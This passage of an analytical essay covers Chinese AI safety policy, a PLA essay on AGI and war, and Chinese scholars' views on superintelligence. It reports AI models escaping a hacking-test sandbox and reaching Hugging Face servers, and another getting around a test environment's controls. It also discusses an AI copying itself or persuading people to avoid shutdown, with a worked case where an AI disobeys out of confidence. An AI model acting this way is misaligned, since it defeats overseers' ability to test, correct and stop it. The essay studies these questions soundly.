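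China's national emergency response plan of 2025 puts AI security incidents in the same category as earthquakes and epidemics. This is weak evidence that officials expect AI to kill large numbers of people soon, because governments also plan for disasters they think unlikely, and an AI *anquan* incident could be a large data leak. The entry matters in practice because it brings AI into an existing system of emergency work, which under Chinese law covers monitoring and prevention as well as rescue.

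### Why CAICT gave the risk a low priority

TC260 didn't say which of its risks deserve attention first. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, offered a way to decide in *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (November 2025), a report on AI safety governance. In its foreword, the report starts from the AI Plus plan and argues that industry can grow sustainably only with a "safety core" inside its "development flywheel". ChinAI, a newsletter of translations by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, lists the four authors' affiliations as CAICT, an AI industry alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

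CAICT judges each risk by how much harm it would do, how likely it is and how mature the technology behind it is. AI Safety in China summarises the results. Severe risks that are likely and already visible in current systems get high priority. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority, because they do relatively little harm but happen often and involve mature technology. Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI rank below data leaks, at medium-to-low priority. CAICT accepts that the harm would be very great, but it considers this unlikely in the near term and the technology immature. It still recommends long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

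This method lowers the priority of any future danger. Loss of control is unlikely soon mainly because the technology is immature, so CAICT in effect counts the same fact against the risk twice. Anglo-American writers on existential risk usually multiply the harm by the probability instead. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a billion deaths is an expected loss of a million lives, which is far worse than any chatbot leak. CAICT could reply that a list of priorities is meant to guide what regulators and companies do this year, and that nobody yet knows which safeguards would work on a machine that doesn't exist. This reply is fair if the warning signs will come early enough, but they might not in the "leap" scenario in TC260's second version, published two months earlier.

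CAICT's own testing follows the same priorities. Alongside the report, it released security assessments of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, rating nine medium risk and two high risk. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. Tests for anything like a wish to escape have become harder to find. ChinAI notes that CAICT's first safety benchmark, in April 2024, had categories called "Appeal for power" and "Inclination for anti-humanity", but the update for the first quarter of 2025 reported only on hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods as fact. The CAICT report acknowledges that foreign evaluations tend to look for frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones tend to look for compliance with domestic laws, policies and values.

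The report also contains nothing about AI and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, has publicly stressed those risks. This omission alone doesn't show that the institute is unconcerned about them. The low ranking of loss of control is firmer evidence of the institute's views, because the report discusses that risk and gives reasons for the ranking.

### From Xi's speech to *Qiushi*

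A speech by Xi Jinping has more authority than any other Chinese text on AI. On 17 July 2026, Xi spoke at the opening of the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, which he had never attended before. He said that AI should "always remain under human control" and called for close attention to both the technology's intrinsic risks and the risks that derive from it. He also compared AI to a *qianlima*, the legendary horse that covers a thousand *li* in a day, and said that it should run both fast and steadily. The first of the speech's four proposals was about openness and innovation, and the second was about risk.

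A month later, Chen Boliang and Li Minrong (2026) explained the horse metaphor in *让人工智能这匹千里马跑得又快又稳*, published in the *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper. Both are researchers at a provincial centre for the study of Xi's thought. They wrote that steadiness without speed is stagnation, and that speed without steadiness is a gamble. They argue for speed because AI is increasingly a winner-takes-all business, in which a country that is one step slow may be locked out of an established ecosystem. This is a kind of race, but over products and standards, not superintelligence. Their case for steadiness lists hallucinations, faulty data, harmful information and technology that gets out of control in a single sentence, as if these were problems of similar size.

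On 24 July the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, published a longer article by Zhong Yan, prompted by an accident at OpenAI. During a test of hacking ability, two of the company's models had broken out of their isolated environment, reached the internet and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to look for material about the test. Zhong (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, compared them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. He then cited Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that turns the planet into paper clips, and Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10–20% chance that people lose control completely. He also quoted Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who thinks such fears project human behaviour onto machines.

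Party readers could therefore find the standard Anglo-American arguments on an official site, along with a sceptic's reply. Zhong concluded that loss of control is a real risk, but that refusing to develop or use AI is by no means the answer. He criticised the United States for paying too little attention to safety and the EU for regulating so strictly that it harms innovation, which places China comfortably between them. His cautionary example was American, but within weeks there was also a Chinese case. Reuters reports that in August Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the controls of a British AI Security Institute testing environment.

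Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, set out quite different priorities in his essay of 13 September in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's journal. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reports that he listed six major risks, beginning with AI "directly threatening our political security, institutional security, and ideological security", by which he meant hostile forces using it to fabricate political rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and in bulk. Cyber threats also rank high. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws, though he didn't allege that anyone had used them against China.

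Other dangers in the essay include foreign intelligence services that use AI to collect state and commercial secrets and, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) reports, leading AI countries that monopolise technical standards in the name of national security. Thorbecke noted in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Chen did not mention human extinction. The contrast was clear because Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for slower development at the frontier the day before. There is no sign that Chen timed his essay as a response.

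The omission reflects Chen's job more than the government's view of extinction. His ministry is responsible for dealing with spies, subversion and leaks, and a health minister would have listed different risks. The CAC, which published the essay, had also guided the frameworks in which loss of control appears. Three days earlier, Concordia AI had reported that the CAC was flagging loss of control and biological risks. Chen also made his warnings part of a programme for growth. In Cowhig's (2026) translation in *PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, he wants China to treat AI as a strategic industry, with innovation as the main driving force and security as "the baseline requirement". China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) accordingly presented the essay as a call for rules that would keep AI development healthy and orderly.

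The strongest language so far appeared in *Qiushi* on 16 November 2026. As jacquesthibs reports, the journal warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Its term was *zhineng baofa* (智能爆发), which some Chinese readers take as a looser "intelligence burst", though the warning about survival is the same in either translation. *Baofa* is the word for the outbreak of a war or the eruption of a volcano. *Baozha* (爆炸), the usual word for an explosion, would have referred more clearly to the theory of self-improving machines.

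Readers disagree about how much the article matters. Matt Sheehan, the Carnegie analyst, calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. jacquesthibs points out that others may read it as the journal's own view rather than a shift in policy. Both readings can be right. The commentary on the CAC's website had already connected loss of control with human survival, but the idea had never appeared in so senior a publication. *Qiushi* published the article three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen, so a diplomatic motive is possible here too. But the journal instructs Party officials, so it seems unlikely that the message was meant only for Americans.

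Showing that policy has changed would take other evidence, such as a State Council plan that mentions the danger or a rule that requires companies to test for it. Company leaders might also talk differently if policy had changed. According to jacquesthibs, Chinese companies now seem to expect AGI but not superintelligence. If so, the Party's journal has warned of a danger that Chinese industry doesn't yet believe in.

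### Human survival and the Party's security

Critics suspect that foreigners hear what they want to hear in Chinese talk of AI safety. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and propaganda, made this case in 2025 by looking at the standards companies must actually meet. To launch a model legally in China, a company must first register it with the CAC and satisfy the regulator's requirements. New standards, in force since November 2025, cover 31 safety risks, headed by violations of "core socialist values", such as undermining national unity. Developers must test their models on a bank of at least 2,000 questions and update the bank every month.

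A set of sample questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standards, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and certain public artworks as possible terrorism or extremism. Colville asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models named none and replied that the government was working hard to preserve the culture of all ethnic groups. Alibaba's named some and praised official efforts. Ten of the 17 companies that signed a much-praised safety pledge in December 2024 also contributed to these standards, so Colville thinks the standards show what the companies meant by "safety" when they signed.

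*La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* (2026), in the French journal Le Grand Continent, reads Chen Yixin's essay in the same way and argues that the Party worries above all that AI could weaken its political control.

Sheehan, by contrast, argues that "AI safety" in Chinese policy documents has begun to include international concerns such as existential risk. His colleague Scott Singer finds a "surprising consensus" on safeguards among leading developers in both countries. The documents support them to some extent. TC260 included biological weapons and self-replicating AI in the first version of its framework, and neither is a useful pretext for censorship. In November 2025 the State Council's information office also warned, in a white paper on arms control, about combining AI with chemicals that have both civilian and military uses.

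The two sides mostly rely on different documents. The evidence for shared concern comes largely from frameworks, white papers and voluntary pledges, while the evidence for political control comes from a test that a company must pass before it can sell anything. TC260's first framework included no comparable test for loss of control. The 2026 guidelines on agents go partway towards one. They call on developers to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour and leave final decisions to users. Critics are therefore right that the political kind of *anquan* has been enforced more strongly, but that doesn't mean the catastrophic risks are included only for show. A regulator that can make companies check their models against 31 kinds of forbidden content could also make them check for dangerous capabilities, largely through the existing process.

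### State abuse and slowing down

Colville adds that some Western lists of catastrophic risks include AI that helps an authoritarian government shape public opinion. TC260's list does not include this risk. The 2024 framework describes government departments as users who might type secrets into a chatbot or rely too much on a machine's decisions. It calls for strict measures against systems that profile people's identity, preferences and "personal mindset", but doesn't mention officials as possible offenders. It also doesn't discuss what the police might do with the AI tools that the State Council later promoted in the AI Plus plan.

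In a *Beijing Youth Daily* column of 21 September, *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人*, Yu Yongjie (2026) took the abuse of AI seriously but did not consider that the state might abuse it. He argued that people, not technologies, have caused humanity's disasters, and that the people to fear are those who hold the weapon. In America, he wrote, nobody can restrain rich companies because they fund candidates and lobby the government. He claimed that in China any force that begins to harm society's basic welfare will be corrected, and suggested that this may be why Chinese people are calmer about AI. He ended by calling for a strong state that truly represents the people.

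Yu's worry about companies resembles MacAskill and Moorhouse's fear of obedient AI in the wrong hands, but their fear extends to rulers. Yu assumes the state has good intentions, so has no reason to ask who would correct it. This is one column and not policy, but an editor in Beijing would find it much harder to publish an argument that questioned the state's intentions.

Chinese scholars can go further than officials, within limits. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, has called for a comprehensive AI law that would, among other things, keep AI from improperly expanding the power of public as well as private bodies. He also wants the State Council to have explicit authority to suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk systems, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. Zhou concedes that Chinese lawyers disagree on whether the country needs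 such a law.

His emergency brake is different from a general slowdown, which none of the official texts recommends. TC260's 2024 principles included an instruction to "prioritize the innovative development of AI", and even the *Qiushi* article on human survival contained no call to go slower. When American company heads urged a slowdown in September 2026, the *Global Times*, a Party-owned newspaper, called their appeal a Cold War tactic. A pause that held everyone at their current level would preserve the American lead, so the suspicion is understandable. But the American government did not want to slow down either, so the disagreement was partly between governments and a few alarmed companies. Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, reached almost the opposite conclusion from Amodei, saying that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they reach the level at which they could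 "also feel the risks".

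## A Chinese military essay on war with AGI, beside Indian and European defence texts

On 21 January 2025 *PLA Daily*, the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), published what is probably the clearest public writing on AGI by Chinese military scholars. In "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI" (AGI带来的战争思考), Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng warn that AGI could give an advantage to whoever attacks first, and they doubt that people could control a machine smarter than themselves. The essay offers a small view of China's defence sector. Analysts who say that China isn't racing to AGI rely mostly on civilian documents, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who called the race a fiction, acknowledged that he could not see into that sector. Indian and European defence institutions published texts on military AI within a few months, but these focused on whether systems work as intended.

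### The authors, the newspaper and the acronym

Rong and Hu both belong to the College of Joint Operations at China's National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu was a major general and the chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Xi Jinping signed the order for one of Hu's military honours. Hu has taught a large part of the officer corps, and by 2020 his audio course on the science of war had more than 33 million plays on the PLA's education platform.

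The essay filled a page in a long-running column on "intelligentized warfare", the PLA's term for war shaped by AI. In the Chinese scheme, this stage follows mechanized war, fought with tanks and aircraft, and "informatized" war, which depends on sensors and networks. The newspaper's editors check articles against military and Party positions, but a published argument is not necessarily doctrine, which tells officers how to plan and fight. Rong and Hu mostly pose questions and leave several open.

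The essay's wording settles a translation problem that troubles readers of China's civilian plans, which is whether *tongyong rengong zhineng* means AGI or just software with many uses. The essay writes out the Chinese term once, with "AGI" next to it, and uses the English letters from then on. The editor's note defines AGI as intelligence on a par with people's, so the first meaning is clearly intended. The essay is less clear about how far away AGI is. It calls large language models a representative form of AGI in one place, but elsewhere treats AGI as something that might one day surpass people. Some of its warnings therefore apply to the chatbots of 2025 and others to a machine that did not yet exist.

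### Four questions about AGI and war

Rong and Hu begin by rejecting the view that AGI is merely an "enabling" (*funeng*, 赋能) technology, one that improves existing weapons without changing war itself. They concede that cyber weapons once raised similar hopes and now look overrated. They think AGI is different because it would react faster and know more than any person, and above all because it would accelerate science and technology. The Anglo-American account relies on the same acceleration, though Rong and Hu don't take it as far as an intelligence explosion. *Funeng* is a standard term in Chinese economic policy, and the State Council used it later that year in the AI Plus plan to describe what AI would do for China's development.

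Rong and Hu then ask whether AGI would end war. The hopeful case rests on the historian Geoffrey Blainey's argument that wars start when governments misjudge each other's strength or will. If AGI judged these better, there would be fewer wars. Rong and Hu reply that not all wars start this way, and that an opaque machine nobody has used in battle would create its own "artificial intelligence fog". Accurate predictions might also make leaders overconfident and tempt them to gamble. Blainey's theory also supports an objection they don't raise. If wars start when two sides disagree about who would win, an AGI that only one side has, or that each side trains on its own secret data, could widen the disagreement.

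Rong and Hu define the ultimate deterrent as a threat so powerful that nobody can carry it out, as with nuclear weapons under mutually assured destruction. They see a dilemma in using AGI this way, over who may decide to fire. If people keep the decision, they think, the threat loses much of its force, and if AGI takes it, a machine with no connection to human life decides who dies. The first claim is doubtful. People have kept control of nuclear launches for decades without making the threat empty, because an enemy only has to believe that retaliation is likely. The second possibility leads them to ask whether people could control a powerful AGI, a question they leave open. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he has never seen something less intelligent control something more intelligent.

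Some American military writers are more confident. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026) predicts that AI will entirely control at least the decisive early battles after 2030. It concludes that any country that keeps people "in the loop", approving decisions, or "on the loop", supervising them, will lose. Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (Marine Corps University Press, 2026) expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade, immediately and totally disrupting strategic thought. Rong and Hu give no date and insist on human control.

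They defend that position when they ask whether AGI would change the nature of war. Machines might do all the fighting, or a simulation might settle the outcome before anyone fires. They also suggest, following the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari, that a machine with command of language could get people to pull the trigger themselves. It could fake battlefield reports and weaken a country's will to fight before the war begins. But they argue that war would still mean forcing an enemy to submit, and that its essence would still lie in "human nature", by which they mean culture, history, behaviour and values. They say no machine can fully copy these, so AI must stay under human control and be "aligned" with human values. They also say AI needs human control because it may be misused in a moment of passion, which is an odd reason because human control would leave the passionate person in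 charge.

Finally, they ask whether AGI would overturn the theory of war. They accept that it could reread the classics and produce ideas of its own, but they say it is "fundamentally incapable" of the practical side of war. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of AGI at the top of the page. A machine that matched people could presumably learn from exercises and combat, as officers do. Hu himself spent much of his career building simulations on the assumption that some of that experience can be put into a computer.

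### When striking first pays

The essay's most important claim, made in a single sentence, is that AGI gives the attacker an advantage, so striking first becomes the best defence, which creates new "security dilemmas" and makes war more likely. In a security dilemma, one country's steps to protect itself look to its rival like preparations for an attack. Rong and Hu present this as a danger and don't recommend that China strike first. Their closing advice is to guard against an adversary's "AGI surprise strike".

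To illustrate the argument, suppose a government values peace at 0, a war it starts at −20 and a war its rival starts at −100. If it thinks the rival will attack with probability *q*, waiting has an expected value of −100*q*, so striking first is better whenever *q* is above 20%. The rival can make the same calculation. Each side's fear of attack makes it more likely to strike first, which gives the other a reason to raise its estimate of *q*, even if neither wants a war.

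The figures are invented, but the argument needs the gap between −20 and −100 to come from *moving first*, and an advantage for the attacker doesn't guarantee this. If autonomous weapons could overrun any defence at any time, a country that waited could still counterattack successfully, so it would lose little by waiting. The danger arises when the first strike destroys the victim's means of reply, for example by disabling its command networks and its drones on the ground. Rong and Hu move from an attacker's advantage to a first-mover's advantage without saying so. The swarms and speed they describe are a reason to think the two might go together, but they don't prove it.

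The argument also works only if the attacker escapes serious retaliation. Secure second-strike forces, such as nuclear submarines and mobile missiles, are meant to survive an attack and retaliate. If retaliation is nearly certain, the war that a government starts might be worth −90 instead of −20, and striking first is the better choice only when *q* is above 90%. The argument therefore mostly fails for a nuclear war between two well-armed states. James Fearon made a similar point in the RAND volume. Rong and Hu mention mutually assured destruction only as an example of deterrence and don't ask whether it would survive AGI, which is surprising for two scholars at a nuclear power's defence university.

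Chinese scholars disagree about whether AI weakens nuclear deterrence. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, argued that AI strengthens the conventional deterrence of great powers but does not affect the stability that rests on nuclear weapons. They were writing about neural networks that process data according to clear rules, so their conclusion may not apply to AGI. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao (2024), in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响*, a study of American military strategy, expected AI to weaken nuclear deterrence because it spreads easily and is hard to trace. A government can't threaten to retaliate against an attacker it can't identify, so submarines that survive an anonymous attack on its command systems are of limited use.

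There are other replies to the second-strike objection. Submarines are safe because they are hard to find, and a machine that greatly accelerated science might find them. As Karl Mueller pointed out in reply to Fearon, it would be enough for a government to believe that its rival was close to finding them. A government that feared for its nuclear forces might also let a machine launch them automatically, which would protect its ability to retaliate but add the risk of an accidental war. And nuclear forces may not deter a limited conventional attack, since the victim might not think a few destroyed airfields were worth a nuclear exchange. So Rong and Hu's argument is weakest for all-out nuclear war and stronger for a conventional clash between nuclear powers, or for a war against a country with no nuclear weapons.

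### Borrowed authorities

Nearly all the authorities cited in the essay are foreign. Rong and Hu cite Blainey, Hinton and Harari, as well as a wargame study from "Cornell University" in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks. The researchers came from Stanford, Georgia Tech, Northeastern and the Hoover Institution's wargaming centre, but they had posted their paper on a preprint server hosted at Cornell, and journalists often gave Cornell as the source. The essay reports the finding correctly, since all five models in the study escalated conflicts and some used nuclear weapons even when told to take a neutral position. But the wrong attribution suggests that Rong and Hu learned of the study from the press, although Hu is a wargaming expert himself.

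The essay is therefore poor evidence that Chinese military research has independently found AGI to be dangerous. Rong and Hu had read, or read about, the same well-known warnings as Western newspaper readers. How they used those warnings is more informative. They neither quoted sceptics who call loss of control a fantasy nor presented the warnings as an American attempt to hold China back. They also fitted the borrowed material into older military ideas, such as the fog of war and the claim that war's essence never changes. PLA officers could read about Hinton in their own newspaper 18 months before he appeared on the *Qiushi* website for Party readers in July 2026.

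### Intelligentized warfare before and after the essay

Most PLA writing on AI is about something more modest than AGI. Iida (2022), in *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs*, found that Chinese writers expected officers and machines to make decisions together, each compensating for the other's weaknesses. They thought the change from informatized war could be revolutionary, depending on how far the technology developed. Jia and Wang were more cautious and described AI as improving informatized war, with smarter units in looser networks. Rong and Hu, by contrast, wrote that AGI would disrupt the concept of war far more than mechanization or informatization did.

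Foreign analysts disagree about what the PLA can achieve. In *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, a study from Taiwan's defence research institute, Chai and Hsieh (2024) think the PLA may change its official guideline from winning informatized wars to winning intelligentized ones. They see AI as the PLA's chance to close the gap with the American military. But they expect it to stay behind in military AI in the short term, partly because of American technology restrictions, and to compensate by concentrating on particular fields or combining existing equipment in new ways. Six days after the PLA essay appeared, an American military journal published *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, in which Takagi (2025), a Japanese colonel, asked whether Chinese officers expect too much of the technology.

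The essay seems to have had no successors. Its English translator found that PLA writing in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical subjects such as using DeepSeek's models, buying equipment and connecting AI to command and surveillance systems. Civilian writing on military AI can be just as practical. Sun Bolin's *强军利器的人工智能技术* (2026), written for an automation journal, discusses weapons, combat effectiveness and simulation. Sun opens by praising AI for "enabling" every industry, using the word that Rong and Hu had rejected.

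Officers may have lost interest in AGI once they had useful models to install, or the discussion may have moved to classified papers, where a military would put its real plans for AGI. The public record doesn't show which explanation is right. A single essay with no follow-up shows that senior military scholars have thought about AGI, but not that the PLA is preparing for it.

### Indian and European tests for military AI

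India's defence establishment launched its framework for Evaluating Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ETAI) on 17 October 2024, three months before the PLA essay. Its five principles are reliability and robustness, safety and security, transparency, fairness, and privacy, according to The Week's *Defence ops to get smarter* (2024). The framework sets criteria for judging a system, and the accompanying guidelines set out what developers should do to meet them. Central Chronicle's *AI is revolutionising modern warfare* credits the framework to the Scientific Analysis Group, a laboratory of the state's defence research organisation, DRDO.

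General Anil Chauhan, India's chief of defence staff, said at the launch that AI was revolutionising warfare and concluded that India's systems must be able to resist enemy attacks (DRDO, 2024). Rong and Hu also start from a revolution in war, but they go on to discuss a machine that might escape its owners' control, while Chauhan was thinking of enemies who might fool or sabotage machines India already has. None of ETAI's five principles refers to AGI, and human control isn't one of them, though "safety" is broad enough to include it. Indian writers who worry about terrorists or makers of biological weapons using AI have mostly written about it elsewhere.

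ETAI still seemed to be the main Indian text of its kind in mid-2026. In a July paper for an Indian air-power think tank, Gowri (2026) lists it among the foundations of defence AI, along with a council and a project agency that guide the armed forces' adoption of AI. Gowri wants comprehensive regulation that would support the use of AI in operations.

The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) is much longer, at 106 pages, and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. Its contributors came from arms companies such as Airbus, Thales and MBDA, as well as defence ministries and universities. EU defence ministries approved the paper in December 2024, according to a contributor's page at Delft University of Technology, but its recommendations don't bind them. The paper borrows definitions and methods from the EU's AI Act, although the Act doesn't apply to purely military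 systems. These include the definition of "general-purpose AI", which the paper uses for large language models. The main risks it highlights in these models are false answers, bias and leaks of military secrets.

The paper also gives a low estimate of what AI can do. It describes AI as still in its "relative infancy" and lacking basic abilities, such as driving a vehicle across country from one point to another without GPS. That view leaves little reason to discuss machines that outwit their commanders. The paper's list of 15 threats to European sovereignty does include one hazard close to loss of control, in which an AI system might act outside the authority it has been given and cause an escalation that human oversight can no longer stop. But this hazard concerns a particular system in a particular battle, and most of the other threats concern matters such as foreign suppliers, cyberattacks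 and untrained staff.

The European authors explain how systems fail in practice better than Rong and Hu do. In one of their examples, an enemy covers its anti-aircraft batteries with vegetation overnight, and an aircraft's AI no longer recognises them. Engineers could retrain the model before the next morning's mission, but they would not have time to repeat all the safety tests. The European authors expect this kind of time pressure to shift effort from testing before use to monitoring during use, with automatic fallbacks when something goes wrong. Rong and Hu warn in their PLA essay that countries may send immature AGI weapons into battle, and the European example shows how even a careful military could use a system it had not fully tested.

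Rong and Hu treat human control as the answer to AI's dangers, whereas the European authors warn against relying on people as the last safeguard when technology fails. An operator who mostly watches a screen gets bored, loses skills and may be overloaded when the machine suddenly hands back control. The European authors therefore call for training, clear signals about who is in charge, and tests of the person and machine together. They also accept that some urgent operations may have no human in the loop, provided there are strict ethical rules and fail-safes. The European Defence Agency's publications up to January 2026 include no second paper on trustworthy AI.

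ETAI and the PLA essay differ partly because they are different kinds of document. As the American essays show, military writers readily bring up AGI when they are free to speculate. It would be fairer to compare ETAI with the PLA's own rules for accepting AI equipment, which might also not mention machines that surpass people.

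## Chinese scholars on superintelligence

Rong and Hu left open whether people could control a machine smarter than themselves. Civilian scholars in China have debated this at greater length. Some want to delay superintelligence, and a philosopher in Shanghai thinks it should switch itself off when told to. Others doubt that it will ever exist, or ask who gains from warnings about it. Those who expect it are probably the smaller group. In their Fudan University report, *ASI: Minority Report*, Yang, Liu and Yan (2025) complained that people still treat artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a product of imagination.

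### Whether a dangerous machine needs a mind

In a conversation with a *People's Daily* commentator, Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, argued for delaying superintelligence. The Communist Party newspaper published the conversation on 9 January 2026, and China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried excerpts in English a month later. Zeng describes AGI as an information-processing tool that works at about the human level, and superintelligence as a "life-like entity" that has its own consciousness and surpasses people in every respect. He thinks engineers can handle the familiar problems of tools, such as privacy leaks and disinformation, through repeated rounds of attack, defence and evaluation. But he warns that a superintelligence whose goals differed even slightly from human values could cause a catastrophe, because its abilities would magnify the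 difference.

Zeng also expects today's main training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, to fail. People rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers that people like, but people can't reliably rate answers they can't follow. Zeng's ideal is a superintelligence that develops moral intuition, empathy and altruism by itself. This is the weakest part of his argument. He himself worries that superintelligence might turn out "super-malevolent", and a machine that is free to form its own morality could form one in which people count for little. Its makers would also be no better at telling real altruism from a good imitation than at rating its answers. His practical advice, which doesn't depend on this ideal, is that it is better to "slow down a bit" than to risk something irreversible. That goes further than any of the official safety documents.

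Other Chinese scientists connect danger with consciousness. Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research in China and heads Tsinghua University's AI institute, has warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness". Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2021), including the computer scientist Huang Tiejun, named three sources of risk from AGI: models that nobody can interpret, unreliable algorithms and hardware, and an autonomous consciousness that nobody can control. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on Huang, Zhang Bo and Zhou Bowen, suggests that by consciousness Zhang Bo probably means long-term goals, awareness of its situation and an ability to plan. On that reading, his concern is close to the Americans'. The word still matters, because a regulator waiting for signs of consciousness would have no agreed test for them.

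Wang Weiguang, president of the University of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in a 2026 essay translated by Cowhig that human thought differs from AI in essence. People, he says, think as members of a society, through practical activity, with a history, a culture and an awareness of themselves, and machines have none of these. He accepts that AI can "greatly surpass human thought" and will replace more and more of it, though he thinks it will hardly ever do so completely. He argues that humanity, having been able to create AI, "will surely also be capable of controlling it".

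Wang's conclusion doesn't follow, because people can create things they control badly, such as financial crises. Machines also wouldn't need the culture and history that Wang says they lack to be hard to control. A system could escape its overseers by planning and deceiving better than they do. Since Wang concedes that AI may far surpass human thought, having built it isn't enough to explain why people would stay in charge.

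Other Marxists are more interested in who owns AI. Yuan Wei (2021) holds that AI's benefits and risks both come from its use, which ultimately depends on how a society organises production. *基于ChatGPT的人工智能奇点论反思*, a 2024 critique of the idea of a technological "singularity", argues that believers mistake automatic operation for autonomy and overlook how capital directs technology. The focus on ownership is useful for thinking about unemployment, since who owns the robots largely determines who suffers when they replace workers. It is much weaker on accidents, because a model can escape a test environment whoever owns it. It also makes it easy to conclude that a socialist country has less to fear from AI.

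### The superintelligence that shuts itself down

Yang Qingfeng, the Fudan philosopher who led the *Minority Report*, has written more on superintelligence than anyone else discussed here. In *Reflections on the Continuum Theory of Artificial Intelligence and an Ontological Analysis* (Yang, 2025), he rejects the common view that narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence are stages of a single progression. He compares AI's development to a rock that has cracked but not fully split. The cracks mark where the tool becomes an agent, where the machine becomes a knower with knowledge no human body could have acquired, and, at the deepest, where the basic conditions of human existence change. If he is right, safeguards designed for tools may not work on later forms of AI.

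Yang's evidence for the first crack is thin. He finds a degree of agency in RT-2, a Google DeepMind robot model that could pick an object to use as a makeshift hammer. He does say the article is philosophical speculation and doesn't try to prove that superintelligence is possible.

In *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures* (2025), a paper for the *Journal of Yanbian University*, Yang notes that people don't owe a tool an explanation for throwing it away, but an agent may react. Told to shut down, it might freeze in fear, copy itself elsewhere or persuade people not to shut it down. Yang also reviews remedies proposed by others. Many scholars consider the "Scientist AI" of the Canadian researcher Yoshua Bengio, a system meant to explain the world without pursuing goals in it, too idealistic. "Superalignment", or giving a superintelligence human values, requires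 the weak to defeat the strong. Other proposals would weaken the machine through distillation or by training it on synthetic data until its performance collapses. The inventor of the "Gödel bomb", a logical trap planted inside the machine, has given up on the idea.

Yang proposes instead that the system take "humans as ends", a phrase from Immanuel Kant's moral philosophy, as its supreme principle. When people order it to shut down, it should shut itself down without arguing or copying itself. Elsewhere he compares this to human self-sacrifice.

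The proposal describes how a well-behaved superintelligence would act, but it doesn't explain how anyone would create one. A system will shut down on command if it already holds the principle and takes it to require obedience, but a system that doesn't hold the principle has no reason to adopt it when someone tries to turn it off. It may well have a reason to resist, because almost any goal is harder to achieve once you have been turned off. Anglo-American writers have made this argument for years, and it doesn't require the system to be afraid or conscious. Developers would therefore have to instil the principle beforehand and check that it had taken hold, which is the task of superalignment and raises the same paradox that Yang himself pointed out.

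Even a system that held the principle might refuse to shut down. Suppose it runs a country's hospitals and believes, with probability *p*, that staying on will do people 10 units of good. Otherwise staying on will do 90 units of harm, and shutting down counts as 0. The expected value of staying on is 10*p* − 90(1 − *p*), or 100*p* − 90, which is positive whenever *p* is above 90%. A system that cared only about people's welfare would therefore disobey if it was sure enough of its own judgement. This invented example shows why the British computer scientist Stuart Russell wants AI systems to remain uncertain about what people want. An uncertain system would treat the order to shut down as evidence that it had misjudged something, and would lower *p*.

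A stricter Kantian reading works better. Treating people as ends can mean respecting their decisions, even bad ones, in which case the system should stop when told to, whatever it thinks of the consequences. But if the operator orders a shutdown and the patients beg the machine to continue, the principle supports both of these conflicting decisions. This reading also fits badly with Yang's ban on persuasion, since giving someone honest reasons is an ordinary way of respecting them. A ban on manipulation would be easier to defend.

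The idea is still somewhat useful as a target. Developers can observe whether today's models comply, argue or copy themselves when told to stop, and can train them not to copy themselves. A plain rule, such as "stop when an authorised person says so", would be easier to test than a principle about human ends.

Yang's other writings make the proposal harder to accept. According to *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), a notice from his research centre, the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, his book argues that the greatest threat is "autonomous logic" rather than malice, and that a machine that pursued human goals without limit could "reset" civilisation even if its values were aligned. A supreme principle of serving human ends might therefore be part of the danger. In the article on continuity, Yang also suggests that unconditional trust may be all that people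 can offer superintelligence, like the trust in God that made Abraham ready to kill his son. People who trusted a machine that much would be unlikely to want an off switch.

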